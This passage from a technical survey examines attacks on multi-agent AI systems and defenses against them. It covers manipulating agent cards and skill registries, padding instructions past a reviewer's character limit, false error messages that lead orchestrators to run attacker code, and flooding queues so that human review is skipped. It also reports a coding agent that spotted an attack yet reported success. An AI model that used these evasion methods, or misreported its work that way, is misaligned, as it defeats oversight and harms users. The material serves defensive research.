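The same researchers built SecCard, a checker that examines a card before its text reaches the orchestrator. SecCard first rejects files that lack required fields. It then applies fixed rules to find warning signs, such as commands, superlatives, hidden characters and skills that don't fit the description. Each sign adds points, and SecCard labels a card suspicious at three points and malicious at eight. Finally, a separate language model, called the judge, reads the card and gives its own verdict. The judge has no tools or memory, so an instruction that fools it can only cause a wrong verdict.

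The rules rated Einstein's card only suspicious because its sentence about recommendations is worded like marketing. Language-model judges recognized the sentence as an attempt to steer the choice and rated the card malicious.

For a controlled test, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten altered versions of each, one for each type of attack. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). With so few originals, the true rate of false flags could easily be several times higher. On the full set of real cards, it wrongly flagged 5.0%.

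The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 cards containing attacks. The share that the nine judges caught ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. Five of the nine show how much the choice of judge matters:

| Judge | Doubtful real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards wrongly flagged | Synthetic attack cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
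| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged every doubtful real card, but an operator who followed its verdicts would reject almost half of the honest agents. Mistral Nemo did well on the doubtful real cards and very badly on the synthetic ones, so an operator should test a judge on several kinds of card. Benign cards are so much more common that even GPT-5.5 produced many false alarms, and 14 of the 39 real cards it flagged were harmless.

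These figures are for the judge alone, and the checker's rules might catch some of what a weak judge misses. The tests also didn't measure whether the altered cards would have fooled an orchestrator, and no attacker adjusted a card after seeing a verdict.

The judge reads only the first six kilobytes of a card's text, which is enough for more than 95% of the surveyed cards but looks easy to exploit. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi attacked a copy of a skill registry's review system in which a language model read only the first 10,000 characters of each file. They put malicious instructions after that point. The system blocked none of these files and labelled 87.1% of them clean. An operator can avoid this by refusing any card whose text exceeds the judge's limit.

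### How much the wording matters

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, measured how far small changes to a card affect the choice. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 106 requests to book flights, together with a list of agent cards. The list included a genuine ticketing agent and a copy with a different address, which stood for the attacker's agent. In each trial, the two cards differed in one respect:

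| Difference between the cards | Preferred card | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One name three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description pasted in three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One positive description and one negative | Positive | About 98% |
| Two descriptions with similar tones | Slightly more positive | 84% |

The repeated description is the clearest evidence of bias, because repeating a text adds no information. The result for positive and negative descriptions is less surprising, since a negative description gives a sensible reader a reason to choose another agent. Qiao and colleagues don't report a trial with two identical cards, so part of each preference could come from something else, such as list order.

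The skill-registry study supports the general finding in newer models, including GPT-5. Across four models, agents picked the skill with the altered description 77.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Exaggerated claims of ability and phrases urging the agent to use the skill worked best. Claims of security or active maintenance also helped.

An agent can choose only from the skills that a search returns, and Saha and colleagues also manipulated the search results. They added about 20 tokens of text to a skill's file to make the skill look more relevant to a search term. The altered skill ranked in the top three 56% of the time against 20 popular skills from the same category, compared with about 14% if the ranking were random.

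Counting downloads made this attack harder but did not stop it. Saha and colleagues copied a real registry's ranking formula, in which popularity adds $0.08\log(1+\text{downloads})$ to the score. Because of the logarithm, 10,000 downloads add only about a third more to the score than 1,000 do. With an average number of downloads, altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. Among new skills, an altered version with no downloads won 94% of the time at launch but only 40% an hour later, after its competitors had gained some downloads.

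An agent's label, like its description, can influence routing. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests an orchestrator that supervises four agents, one of which has a hidden harmful goal. The orchestrator sees a label for each agent, such as the name of its model or whether it belongs to the same family of models as the orchestrator. The orchestrator obtained the harmful agent's reply in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed.

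The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the mix of models also changes between the examples the paper compares. A cleaner test would keep the same four models and change only the information the orchestrator receives.

### What a signature proves

A2A lets a provider sign its card. The provider first puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the signature, and then computes the signature from the text and a private key. The orchestrator checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the card's content, even by one character.

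Checking the signature on an agent's card stops some serious attacks. Habler, Huang and colleagues warned in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) that an attacker could publish a forged card to hijack tasks and steal data. An attacker might copy a trusted provider's card and change only the address, so that the hospital's X-rays go to the attacker. The copied signature would no longer match the altered card, and signing the copy with a different key would also fail if the hospital accepts only the real provider's key.

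A signature can't show that the claims on a card are true. If a vendor signs a card claiming that its agent reads chest X-rays with 99% accuracy, the signature is valid even if the real figure is 60%. Ghumare makes a similar point about trust in the second part of the guide. After checking a signature, the operator still has to decide whether to give work to the organization that holds the key.

How the orchestrator gets the key also matters. In Ghumare's sample code, the public keys are on the same website as the agent. An attacker who takes over that website could replace both the card and the keys, and a client that downloads the current keys would accept the forgery. The hospital could instead store the key when it first approves the vendor, although it would then need a safe way to learn of new keys. According to *Card signing*, in the documentation for the agent framework AG2, the client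 accepts a card if any of its signatures is valid. This lets a provider sign with both its old and new keys while it switches between them, but a stolen old key also keeps working until every client stops trusting it.

Proof of identity can even do harm if the orchestrator gives too much weight to identity. Mao and colleagues tested three countermeasures with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, in three harnesses. A *harness* is the software that runs the orchestrator and passes messages between it and the agents. The figures are scores for the harm done by the end of a task, so lower is better:

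| | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Require a check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Harm rose in all three harnesses when the orchestrator received proof that the labels were genuine, though the change in OpenClaw was tiny. Mao and colleagues argue that proof makes a label more persuasive without making the agent behind it any safer. They recommend hiding the labels, which improved 20 of their 24 measurements. However, most of those measurements concern how the orchestrator reached its decision. Harm fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two.

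### Approved lists, track records and trial tasks

The operator can keep strangers' text out of the decision simply by limiting the choice to agents it has approved. Qiao and colleagues suggest an independent registry of vetted agents, with a standard format for cards. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* describes a company registry in which users need permission to look up agents. If there are only a few approved agents, the hospital's staff can also write the descriptions themselves, so that no provider's wording reaches the orchestrator.

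An approved list can still include malicious skills if the approval process lets them through. Saha and colleagues added malicious instructions to 47 skills that had passed their copy of a registry's checks, making 94 malicious versions. When the instructions were in plain words, the checks flagged all 94. But the registry blocked only skills rated malicious and attached a warning to suspicious ones, so about 32% would have stayed available. When the researchers reworded the instructions to sound like routine automation, 73.9% escaped blocking.

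Approval can also go out of date, because a provider can change its card, or change the model without changing the card, after the hospital has approved it. The hospital can detect a new card by comparing it with the approved copy, but A2A gives it no way to see a new model, so it would have to notice the change in the agent's results.

A measured track record is harder to fake than a description. An agent network that learned from experience wouldn't have to rely on its agents' descriptions of themselves, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists such learning as an open research question. One difficulty is that measuring accuracy takes a lot of data. Suppose the hospital requires 91% accuracy and an agent's true accuracy is 88%. After 100 scored cases, the margin of error is about six points, so the agent could easily appear to qualify. Reducing the margin to three points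 takes about 450 cases, and a radiologist may have to establish the right answer for each. A new agent has no record and can't build one unless the hospital sends it work.

Before using an agent, a hospital can test it on old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and score the results. This is more informative than asking agents whether they can handle a task, as Trombino and colleagues' method does, because a dishonest agent can answer yes. Trials can still miss rare misbehavior. If an agent deliberately mishandles 2% of cases, a trial with 50 cases has a 36% chance of including none of them. A provider that recognizes a trial can also use its best model for the trial and a cheaper one afterwards. The hospital should therefore keep testing agents by mixing unmarked old cases into their real work.

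### Replies that redirect the orchestrator

An orchestrator that picks a good, honest agent can still go wrong at the next step. Orchestrators adapt as they work, so if one agent reports an error, the orchestrator may call another to fix it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) exploited this adaptability in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*.

In these attacks, a web page or file contained text that imitated an error message. An honest agent read the text and repeated it in its report. The orchestrator mistook it for a real error and called an agent that could run programs, which then ran the attacker's code. Security researchers call a trusted program tricked in this way a *confused deputy*. The attacker never had to contact the orchestrator, because a trusted agent delivered the message.

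Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks with five types of orchestrator and four models from OpenAI and Google. In the main experiment, a malicious web page containing a false error message got the attacker's code to run between 45% and 64% of the time on average, depending on the orchestrator. For individual combinations of model and orchestrator, the rate ranged from 2% to 100%. Older forms of prompt injection, which plant direct commands in the page, succeeded at most 1% of the time. The false error message probably did better because responding to errors is part of an orchestrator's normal work.

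Safe agents did not guarantee a safe system. In several runs, the coding agent recognized the attack and put warnings in the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to be run. A more capable orchestrator did not reliably help either. In one framework, attempts to steal data succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because GPT-4o was better at completing multi-step attacks.

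The attack also worked 58% of the time on average against an orchestrator that gives each agent a turn in a fixed order. A fixed order therefore does not protect the system if one of those agents can run code.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle false error messages better. Mao and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, on a related problem, in which one of the orchestrator's own agents gave harmful advice. When another agent contradicted that advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. The lowest rate was 48.0%. However, the orchestrator kept relying on the harmful agent after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 runs. In many other runs, no agent objected.

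When the orchestrator had to consult all four agents, it accepted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the relevant tasks, down from 63.8%, but the share of tasks in which the harm spread further fell by only five percentage points. Some of the extra replies supported the harmful advice, and some never reached the orchestrator. It received a safer reply in 65.6% of tasks with the OpenCode harness but in only 20.0% with OpenClaw.

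The timing and source of an objection made more difference. The harm spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. The orchestrator still preferred the harmful advice 24.0% of the time when the objection came from its own family of models, and 3.3% of the time when it came from another family. The hospital would therefore do well to get a second opinion from a different vendor's model before anything irreversible happens, though requiring such a check raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

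*SafeFlow* (2026) proposes a defense that doesn't depend on the orchestrator's judgment. It builds a graph of a system's tasks, messages, tool calls and agents, and marks each item with the untrusted sources that influenced it. The marks carry over when one agent quotes or summarizes another. In Triedman and colleagues' attack, the order to run code would still be marked with the malicious web page, even though the orchestrator gave the order. The defense can use these marks before the system does anything irreversible.

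A mark shows only that outside text influenced a decision, not that the decision is bad. If the hospital's orchestrator reads a referring doctor's email and then sends the case to a radiologist, that decision is also marked, though it may be right. Blocking every marked action would stop most useful work, so the operator has to decide which actions outside text may influence. These could include sending a case to another approved reader, but should not include running a program from an email attachment.

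## Queues when too many tasks reach the best agent

A system can fail even when its router sends every task to the right agent, because that agent may receive too many. An agent's *capacity* is the number of tasks it can handle in a given period at its normal quality. *Overload* occurs when an agent receives more tasks than its capacity, so tasks wait, are dropped or are handled less well. Unlike misrouting, which is a fault in a single decision, overload results from many decisions together, so an operator who audits them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

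The strong model can be overloaded even when its *share* of requests stays within a cap. If that share stays at 20% while traffic doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 requests a minute, the strong model's load doubles from 200 to 400 without exceeding the cap. A policy against overload also has to limit the number of tasks per minute.

Accurate routing makes overload more likely because it removes the mistakes that would otherwise spread hard cases among several agents. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that if one expert is more likely to be right than everyone else on every case, the optimal router sends that expert everything. Few teams have such an expert, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale wherever one agent is best at hard cases.

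### How a backlog grows

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a minute and normally sends 20% of them to a strong model that can serve 250. The model has 50 places to spare. Attackers then send a tenth of the traffic and get all of it to the strong model, whether with triggers or with questions that really are hard. The demand is now

$$900\times 0.20+100=280$$

The backlog grows by 30 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting and a new one waits 72 seconds. After an hour, 1,800 are waiting and the delay is over seven minutes. If the attackers stop then, honest users still send 180 requests a minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 70 a minute and takes another 26 minutes to clear.

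The attackers could have managed with less traffic, since demand reaches 250 when they send just over 6% of the total. Their method of reaching the strong model doesn't have to be reliable either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a readable trigger moved only 41% of the weak model's mathematics requests, but the strong model's share still rose to 70.2%. An operator who had planned for the strong model to receive 50% of the traffic, and had added a quarter of that in reserve, would have had capacity for only 62.5% and been overloaded.

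Counting requests also understates the problem, because some requests take far more work than others. If each attack request takes as much work as ten ordinary ones, adding six a minute to the usual 200 is enough to overload the strong model.

### Overload attacks on model services

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for 20-token prompts that make a model write for as long as possible. The search uses only the length of each reply, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. For the three models they priced, finding a prompt cost between 2 and 44 cents.

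They then attacked their own small server with ten prompts a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so dozens were soon running at once. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. Limiting replies to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. A limit of 128 tokens kept the service stable, but few customers would accept answers that short. On a larger server with 16 processors, a low rate of such prompts cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal.

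In apparent contrast, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that long replies barely delayed other users on a modern server. Even when attackers sent 50% to 75% of the requests, honest users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for the first token of their answer. Such servers use *continuous batching*, which admits a new request as soon as any running one finishes. A long reply therefore occupies one slot while short requests pass through the others.

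This protection lasts only while the server has spare memory, which may explain why Li and colleagues' attack worked. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that fills this memory. Each running request holds some memory until it finishes. Once the memory is nearly full, the request at the front of the line may not fit, and everything behind it waits too. A few small extra requests then force the server to interrupt work in progress and redo it later. The attacker can't see the server's memory, but can estimate how full it is from the pauses between tokens in the replies they receive.

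With ordinary readable prompts, this attack raised the average wait for a first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds on one model and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on another. Each run cost the attacker less than a dollar. The tests used one graphics processor, default settings and no quota per customer. In a separate test with a fixed attack, going from two processors to four greatly reduced the delay, and using eight neutralized the attack.

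Load can also pile up in one place without any increase in total work. Operators often spread the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model over several processors. In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent prompts that repeat one token many times. The internal router chose the same few subnetworks each time, so some processors fell behind while others sat idle. With eight processors, the wait for a first token rose by between 20% and 148%.

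The poisoning attack in *Trigger the Straggler*, described earlier, sent 92% to 96% of triggered token assignments to the chosen subnetworks. In live serving, the longest waits for a first token were 1.43 times as long as with ordinary traffic, and throughput fell by 14%.

These experiments show that a model service can fail under low-volume traffic that takes few resources to send, but none of them put a router in front of several separate agents. The routing experiments show that attackers can choose which model receives their traffic. Combining the two attacks looks straightforward, but no one seems to have published a test of it.

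### Assigning a whole batch at once

One way to prevent overload is to give the router each expert's limit. Alves and colleagues divide cases into batches, such as one day's work, and set a maximum for each expert in each batch. A model trained on past decisions estimates the chance $p_{i,a}$ that agent $a$ would be right on case $i$. A solver then assigns the whole batch together:

$$\max_A \sum_{i}\sum_{a} p_{i,a}A_{i,a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i A_{i,a}\le H_{b,a},\quad \sum_a A_{i,a}=1$$

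The variable $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if case $i$ goes to agent $a$ and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one agent, and expert $a$ can take at most $H_{b,a}$ cases in batch $b$.

Suppose the hospital's radiologist has one place left and two X-rays need a reader. The figures are chances of a correct reading:

| | Radiologist | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray A | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| X-ray B | 0.97 | 0.60 |

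A router that assigns the cases in order sends A to the radiologist and B to the model, which yields an expected 1.58 correct readings. A router that considers both cases together sends B to the radiologist and A to the model, which yields 1.92. The radiologist's time helps most where the model is weak, even though the radiologist is slightly more likely to be right on A.

Alves and colleagues tested the method on bank-account fraud with nine simulated analysts and a classifier. They mainly compared it with a router that falls back on the second-best agent when the best has reached capacity. Joint assignment had significantly lower error costs in five of six scenarios, and the average reduction was 8.4%. In the sixth scenario, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

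The operator sets the limits at run time rather than during training, so they can change from day to day. A fixed penalty for consulting an expert, as in ordinary learning to defer, can't adapt to these changes. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) had already published test data in *FiFAR* in which experts' limits vary between batches and some experts are absent.

Joint assignment keeps everyone within their workload limits, but an attacker can still fill the expert's slots. The solver favors cases where the expert seems to add the most, so an attacker who submits images that look difficult for the model and easy for the radiologist will displace honest cases. The method also needs a full batch before it can assign anything, so it doesn't suit urgent cases such as a collapsed lung, which can't wait for the hospital to collect the day's X-rays.

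### A price for joining the queue

When cases arrive one at a time, the router can instead weigh each case against the queue it would join. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) develops this idea for social platforms. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers in 2023 for 60 billion posts a month. Platforms typically send a post to a reviewer if its predicted harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Too many posts qualify at busy times, so reviews come late. At quiet times, reviewers have time to spare while the model misjudges posts just outside the thresholds. The paper's rule sends a post for review only if the expected loss from relying on the model exceeds an estimate of the delay the post would cause. That estimate grows with the number of similar posts already waiting.

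*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to language models backed by human experts. In each round of the paper's model, a question may arrive. The language model answers it and reports a confidence level, and the router either releases the answer or puts the question in the experts' queue. The only information available to the router is the *state*, which consists of the number of questions waiting, $b$, and the confidence level, $j$.

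There are three costs: $c_e$ for releasing a wrong answer, $c_{\text{exp}}$ for using an expert, and $c_{\text{hold}}$ for each round that each question waits. If the model is right with probability $h_j$ at confidence level $j$, releasing its answer has an expected cost of $c_e(1-h_j)$. Sending the question to the queue has a *marginal cost* $M(b)$, made up of the expert's fee and the extra cost that one more waiting question imposes on the future. The best policy is to defer only when

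$$c_e(1-h_j)>M(b),\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad h_j<1-\frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is an accuracy threshold. The router releases answers at or above it and sends the rest to an expert.

Saketos and colleagues prove that the marginal cost never falls as the queue grows. The simplest case is the last round, when no more questions will arrive. If an expert finishes a question in any given round with probability $\mu$, the marginal cost is

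$$M(b)=c_{\text{exp}}+c_{\text{hold}}\left(\frac{b+1}{\mu}-1\right)$$

With an error cost of 10, an expert fee of 1.5, a holding cost of 0.5 and $\mu=0.5$, the threshold falls quickly:

| Questions already waiting | Marginal cost | Accuracy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.4 |

When the queue is empty, a router following the best policy sends an answer with a 70% chance of being right to an expert, because the expected loss from an error is 3 and the loss from review is 2. When two questions are waiting, it releases the same answer unchecked. An attacker can therefore prevent the review of someone else's answer by adding two questions to the queue, without touching that person's request.

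### Learning which answers to trust

The router starts without data on how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It can estimate this only from questions that experts have finished reviewing, because nobody checks the released answers. If the model happens to do well on its first few questions at some level, a router that relies on the average will stop sending questions at that level for review, and will then get no evidence that could correct the overestimate.

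Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate. It starts by treating the model as always wrong. After $n$ reviews with an observed accuracy of $\hat h$, it uses the lowest accuracy $q$ for which

$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h,q)\le \log T+\log\log T$$

$T$ is the planned number of rounds, and kl measures how poorly a true accuracy of $q$ would explain the observed results. With 100,000 rounds, 90 correct answers out of 100 give an estimate of about 0.68. If the threshold is 0.8, the router keeps sending such questions to an expert. With 900 correct out of 1,000, the estimate rises to about 0.84 and the router starts releasing the answers.

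The *regret* of a learning algorithm is how much worse it does than the best policy for someone who knew the accuracies from the start. For $K$ confidence levels, KL-PBD's regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If every accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from the threshold, the regret grows only as $K\log T/\gamma$. The paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in general.

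The experiments used two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and the number of matching answers set the confidence level. On the medical questions, this signal was poor. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. The table shows the larger model's regret on these questions after 100,000 rounds, where a wrong answer costs 1:

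| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 |
| Same rule with plain averages | 2,237 |
| Same rule, taking the confidence score as the accuracy | 2,579 |
| A pessimistic rule that ignores the queue | 7,611 |

KL-PBD did worse than taking the confidence score at face value on one set of mathematics problems, where the score was more informative. Its regret was 424, compared with 232. Ignoring the queue was harmless when experts could finish every question before the next arrived. But when they finished a question in only a fifth of rounds, the queue was full 41% to 56% of the time under routers that ignored it.

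A simulation in the same paper has an awkward lesson for anyone who monitors such a system:

| Chance that an expert finishes a question in a round | Average number waiting | Share of final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 77.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 90.7% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 99.4% |

The average queue stays below one question even when expert help is so scarce that almost a quarter of answers are wrong. The router keeps the queue short by releasing more answers unchecked. An operator who watches only queue length would miss the problem, and should also track the accuracy threshold and the share of answers released without review.

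### What changes when someone is attacking

The theory assumes that questions arrive independently from a fixed source. The router estimates the marginal cost on the assumption that the next rounds will resemble the average of past ones. An attacker can exploit this by sending a burst of questions, because the router gives away places too readily just before they are needed. The regret bounds don't cover question sequences chosen by an attacker.

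Lykouris and Weng allow both arrivals and reviewers' capacity to vary over time, which suits a flu season better. But their rule makes a post less likely to be sent for review when more similar posts are waiting. If someone floods the queue with one type of post, legitimate posts of that type become the least likely to be reviewed. At the hospital, a flood of images resembling collapsed lungs could keep images of real collapsed lungs from reaching the radiologist.

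Saketos and colleagues also assume that experts are always right. The algorithm treats every completed review as correct, so a mistaken review harms the person who asked and distorts the router's later choices. People's accuracy can fall as their workload rises, so the assumption is least likely to hold during an attack.

An attacker can also make the confidence signal misleading, because the router treats all questions at the same confidence level alike. Suppose the model answers half of honest users' questions correctly at one level. If an attacker adds an equal number of easy questions that the model answers correctly at that level, the measured accuracy rises to 75%. With a threshold of 0.6, the router then starts releasing answers to honest users even though half of them are wrong. An attacker could also lower the measured accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate at some level and the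 attacker adds questions it always gets wrong until they make up a third of the total there, the measured accuracy falls to 60%. If the queue is empty and the threshold is 0.8, the router then fills the queue with honest users' answers that were accurate enough to release.

Finally, the model assigns the same cost to every wrong answer, whether it misses a collapsed lung or a sprain, so both kinds of case would lose expert review at the same queue length. The operator could set a higher error cost for dangerous cases. At a marginal cost of 6, raising the error cost from 10 to 100 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.94, so almost all dangerous cases would still reach an expert if there was room.

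### When the queue is full

A full queue leaves the router with four basic choices:

| Choice | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Release the model's answer without review | The user, who may not know that nobody checked it |
| Refuse the task | The user, who has to go elsewhere, and the operator, who loses the work |
| Let the task wait outside the queue | Everyone who arrives later, and urgent cases most of all |
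| Use the second-best agent | The user, who gets a weaker answer, and that agent's other users if it fills up too |

In Saketos and colleagues' model, the router always releases the answer because it has no other action. This keeps the service running, but it helps anyone who wants to avoid review. On a social platform, someone could fill the reviewers' queue with borderline posts and then publish a harmful one.

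Refusing tasks at random hurts honest users most, though it is fairer than it sounds. In the earlier example, the strong model has to turn away 30 of 280 requests a minute, and about 19 of those 30 come from honest users. Sending the 30 to another agent works only if that agent has room for them. Otherwise, that agent becomes overloaded too. If the other agent also has weaker safeguards, an attacker can reach it without a trigger by filling the strong model's queue.

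Queueing suits tasks that lose little from delay, such as a report due tomorrow. But if demand stays above capacity, the queue keeps growing, and the operator eventually has to refuse some requests anyway.

A mixed approach is often better than any of the four. On Lykouris and Weng's platform, the model's decision takes effect immediately and a reviewer can overturn it later. The hospital could likewise release a reading marked "not yet reviewed" and keep the case in the queue. The referring doctor would then know to be careful, but might start to ignore the label if it appears on most readings. For a suspected collapsed lung, calling in another radiologist would probably be better than any option in the table.

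### Rate limits, quotas and reserved places

Limiting each account to ten requests a minute does little in the earlier example, because ten accounts can send all 100 attack requests. Li and colleagues' attack used a single stream of requests and stayed within such a limit. A limit on work, measured in tokens or memory, suits the problem better than a limit on requests.

Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that limits each request to 1,024 tokens at a time, then moves it behind the others. This stopped an attack from a single user, but it slowed legitimate requests that needed long answers, and several attackers together could still clog the queue. A detector that looked for repeated phrases was much less useful, as the service still collapsed after several tens of attack prompts.

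Wang and colleagues discuss several further measures against their attack. Letting small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit removes most of the blocking, and so does sharing service fairly among users. Fair sharing can starve users with legitimately long documents if taken too far. A memory quota works if it applies to each real customer and is low enough that one customer can't fill the server. Per-account quotas are weaker because an attacker can open more accounts.

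The same weakness affects quotas on the strong model. If each account may send it two requests a minute, ten attacking accounts add only 20 requests to the honest 180, which the model can easily handle. With 35 accounts, the attackers use all the spare capacity of 70 requests a minute, and with more they cause an overload. How much harder the quota makes the attack depends on how hard it is to open an account.

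Reserved capacity protects particular users even when the attacker has unlimited accounts. Suppose established customers send 150 of the 180 honest requests each minute, and the operator reserves 160 of the 250 places for them, so all of their requests get through. The other 30 honest requests compete with 100 attack requests for the remaining 90 places, and about nine of the 30 fail. Under random refusal, about 19 honest requests would fail, but here all the failures fall on new customers. Ten reserved places also go unused unless the operator opens them to other requests.

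The hospital could reserve some of the radiologist's time for emergencies in the same way. How well this works depends on how the hospital decides what counts as an emergency. If the word "urgent" in a referral note is enough, an attacker will write it. A request from the emergency department's own system is harder to fake. The hospital also has to accept that the radiologist will sometimes be idle while routine cases wait, because the reserved time must be free when an emergency arrives.

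## Human experts whose accuracy falls with workload

A human expert can be overloaded without a queue forming. When a model's server receives too many requests, some wait or fail, and the operator can see it. A radiologist with too many X-rays may read each one faster, so that every answer arrives on time but more are wrong. A router that still rates the radiologist as its most accurate agent will keep sending cases, which lowers the accuracy it relies on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists human oversight that saturates too quickly among the ways multi-agent systems fail.

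The routers described so far treat an expert's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed. A router that accounts for fatigue must let accuracy vary with workload. An expert's *reliability* $r(\ell)$ is the chance that the expert handles a case correctly after doing $\ell$ cases in the current session.

### A simulated reviewer who tires after 25 cases

Software agents that edit files or run commands often pause for a person's approval before a risky step. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this arrangement. A guard scores each proposed action for risk, lets low-scoring actions through and refers the rest to a reviewer, so it is in effect a router with two destinations. The reviewer's reliability is

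$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\ell-25)\bigr)$$

The reviewer's reliability is 1 for the first 25 reviews and then falls by 0.02 with each further review. It is 0.5 after 50 reviews and reaches its floor of 0.2 after 65, from which point the reviewer misses four out of five dangerous actions.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never referred it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Referring more actions reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan varied the guard's threshold on 125 actions, 83 of them labelled dangerous, for reviewers who tire at different points:

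| Reviews before reliability falls | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For the reviewer who tires after 25 reviews, sending everything let through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than sending 64%.

Needless reviews do harm because they push other actions further down the list. Suppose the guard adds one harmless action at the front of a long list. Every later action moves back one place, and the losses in reliability add up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If two-thirds of the later actions are dangerous, as in Turan's set, the needless review lets through an average of about 0.5 more dangerous actions.

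The order of the actions also matters. If the guard refers everything and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list, the formula gives 52% of them let through. Turan's figure is 57%, which suggests that more of them came late. If they had all come first, 37% would have been let through, fewer than the 42% at the best threshold. A live system can't sort actions that arrive one at a time, but where some delay is acceptable, showing reviewers the riskiest cases first may help as much as referring fewer.

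Turan's result comes from a simulation on 125 actions with an assumed fatigue curve. Turan didn't measure any reviewers, was the only person to label the actions, and deliberately chose many hard ones. The simulated reviewer starts with perfect accuracy and never rests. Once the curve is steep enough, the best share of actions to send to the reviewer is almost inevitably below 100%, and Turan describes the result as a consequence of the model. Still, if real reviewers tire in even roughly this way, an attacker can flood them with actions to exploit their fatigue as well as to cause delay.

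### Routers that allow for a changing expert

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a router called FALCON that takes the expert's workload into account. It sees both the new case and the number of cases it has already sent to the expert in that session. The simulated expert improves while warming up and then tires:

$$r(\ell)=\begin{cases}r_0+(r_{\text{peak}}-r_0)\left(\dfrac{\ell}{\ell_1}\right)^2 & \text{if } \ell\le \ell_1\\[2ex] r_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{r_{\text{peak}}-r_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\ell-\ell_2)}} & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

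Here $r_0$, $r_{\text{peak}}$ and $r_{\text{base}}$ are the starting, highest and lowest reliability. Reliability peaks after $\ell_1$ cases and its decline is steepest at $\ell_2$, with $k$ setting how sharp the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, reliability starts at 90% and reaches almost 100% after ten cases. It is still about 98% after 50, but falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

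Each referral now affects later ones, so the router can't handle each case separately. Suppose the radiologist has read 30 X-rays and has a reliability of 0.90, while the model has a 0.80 chance of reading the next one correctly. Referring that X-ray raises the chance of a correct reading by 0.10, but by Turan's slope it also lowers the radiologist's reliability by 0.02 on each later case. If ten more cases have to go to the radiologist today, the total loss is 0.20, so the model should keep the case. If only three more do, the loss is 0.06 and the router should refer it.

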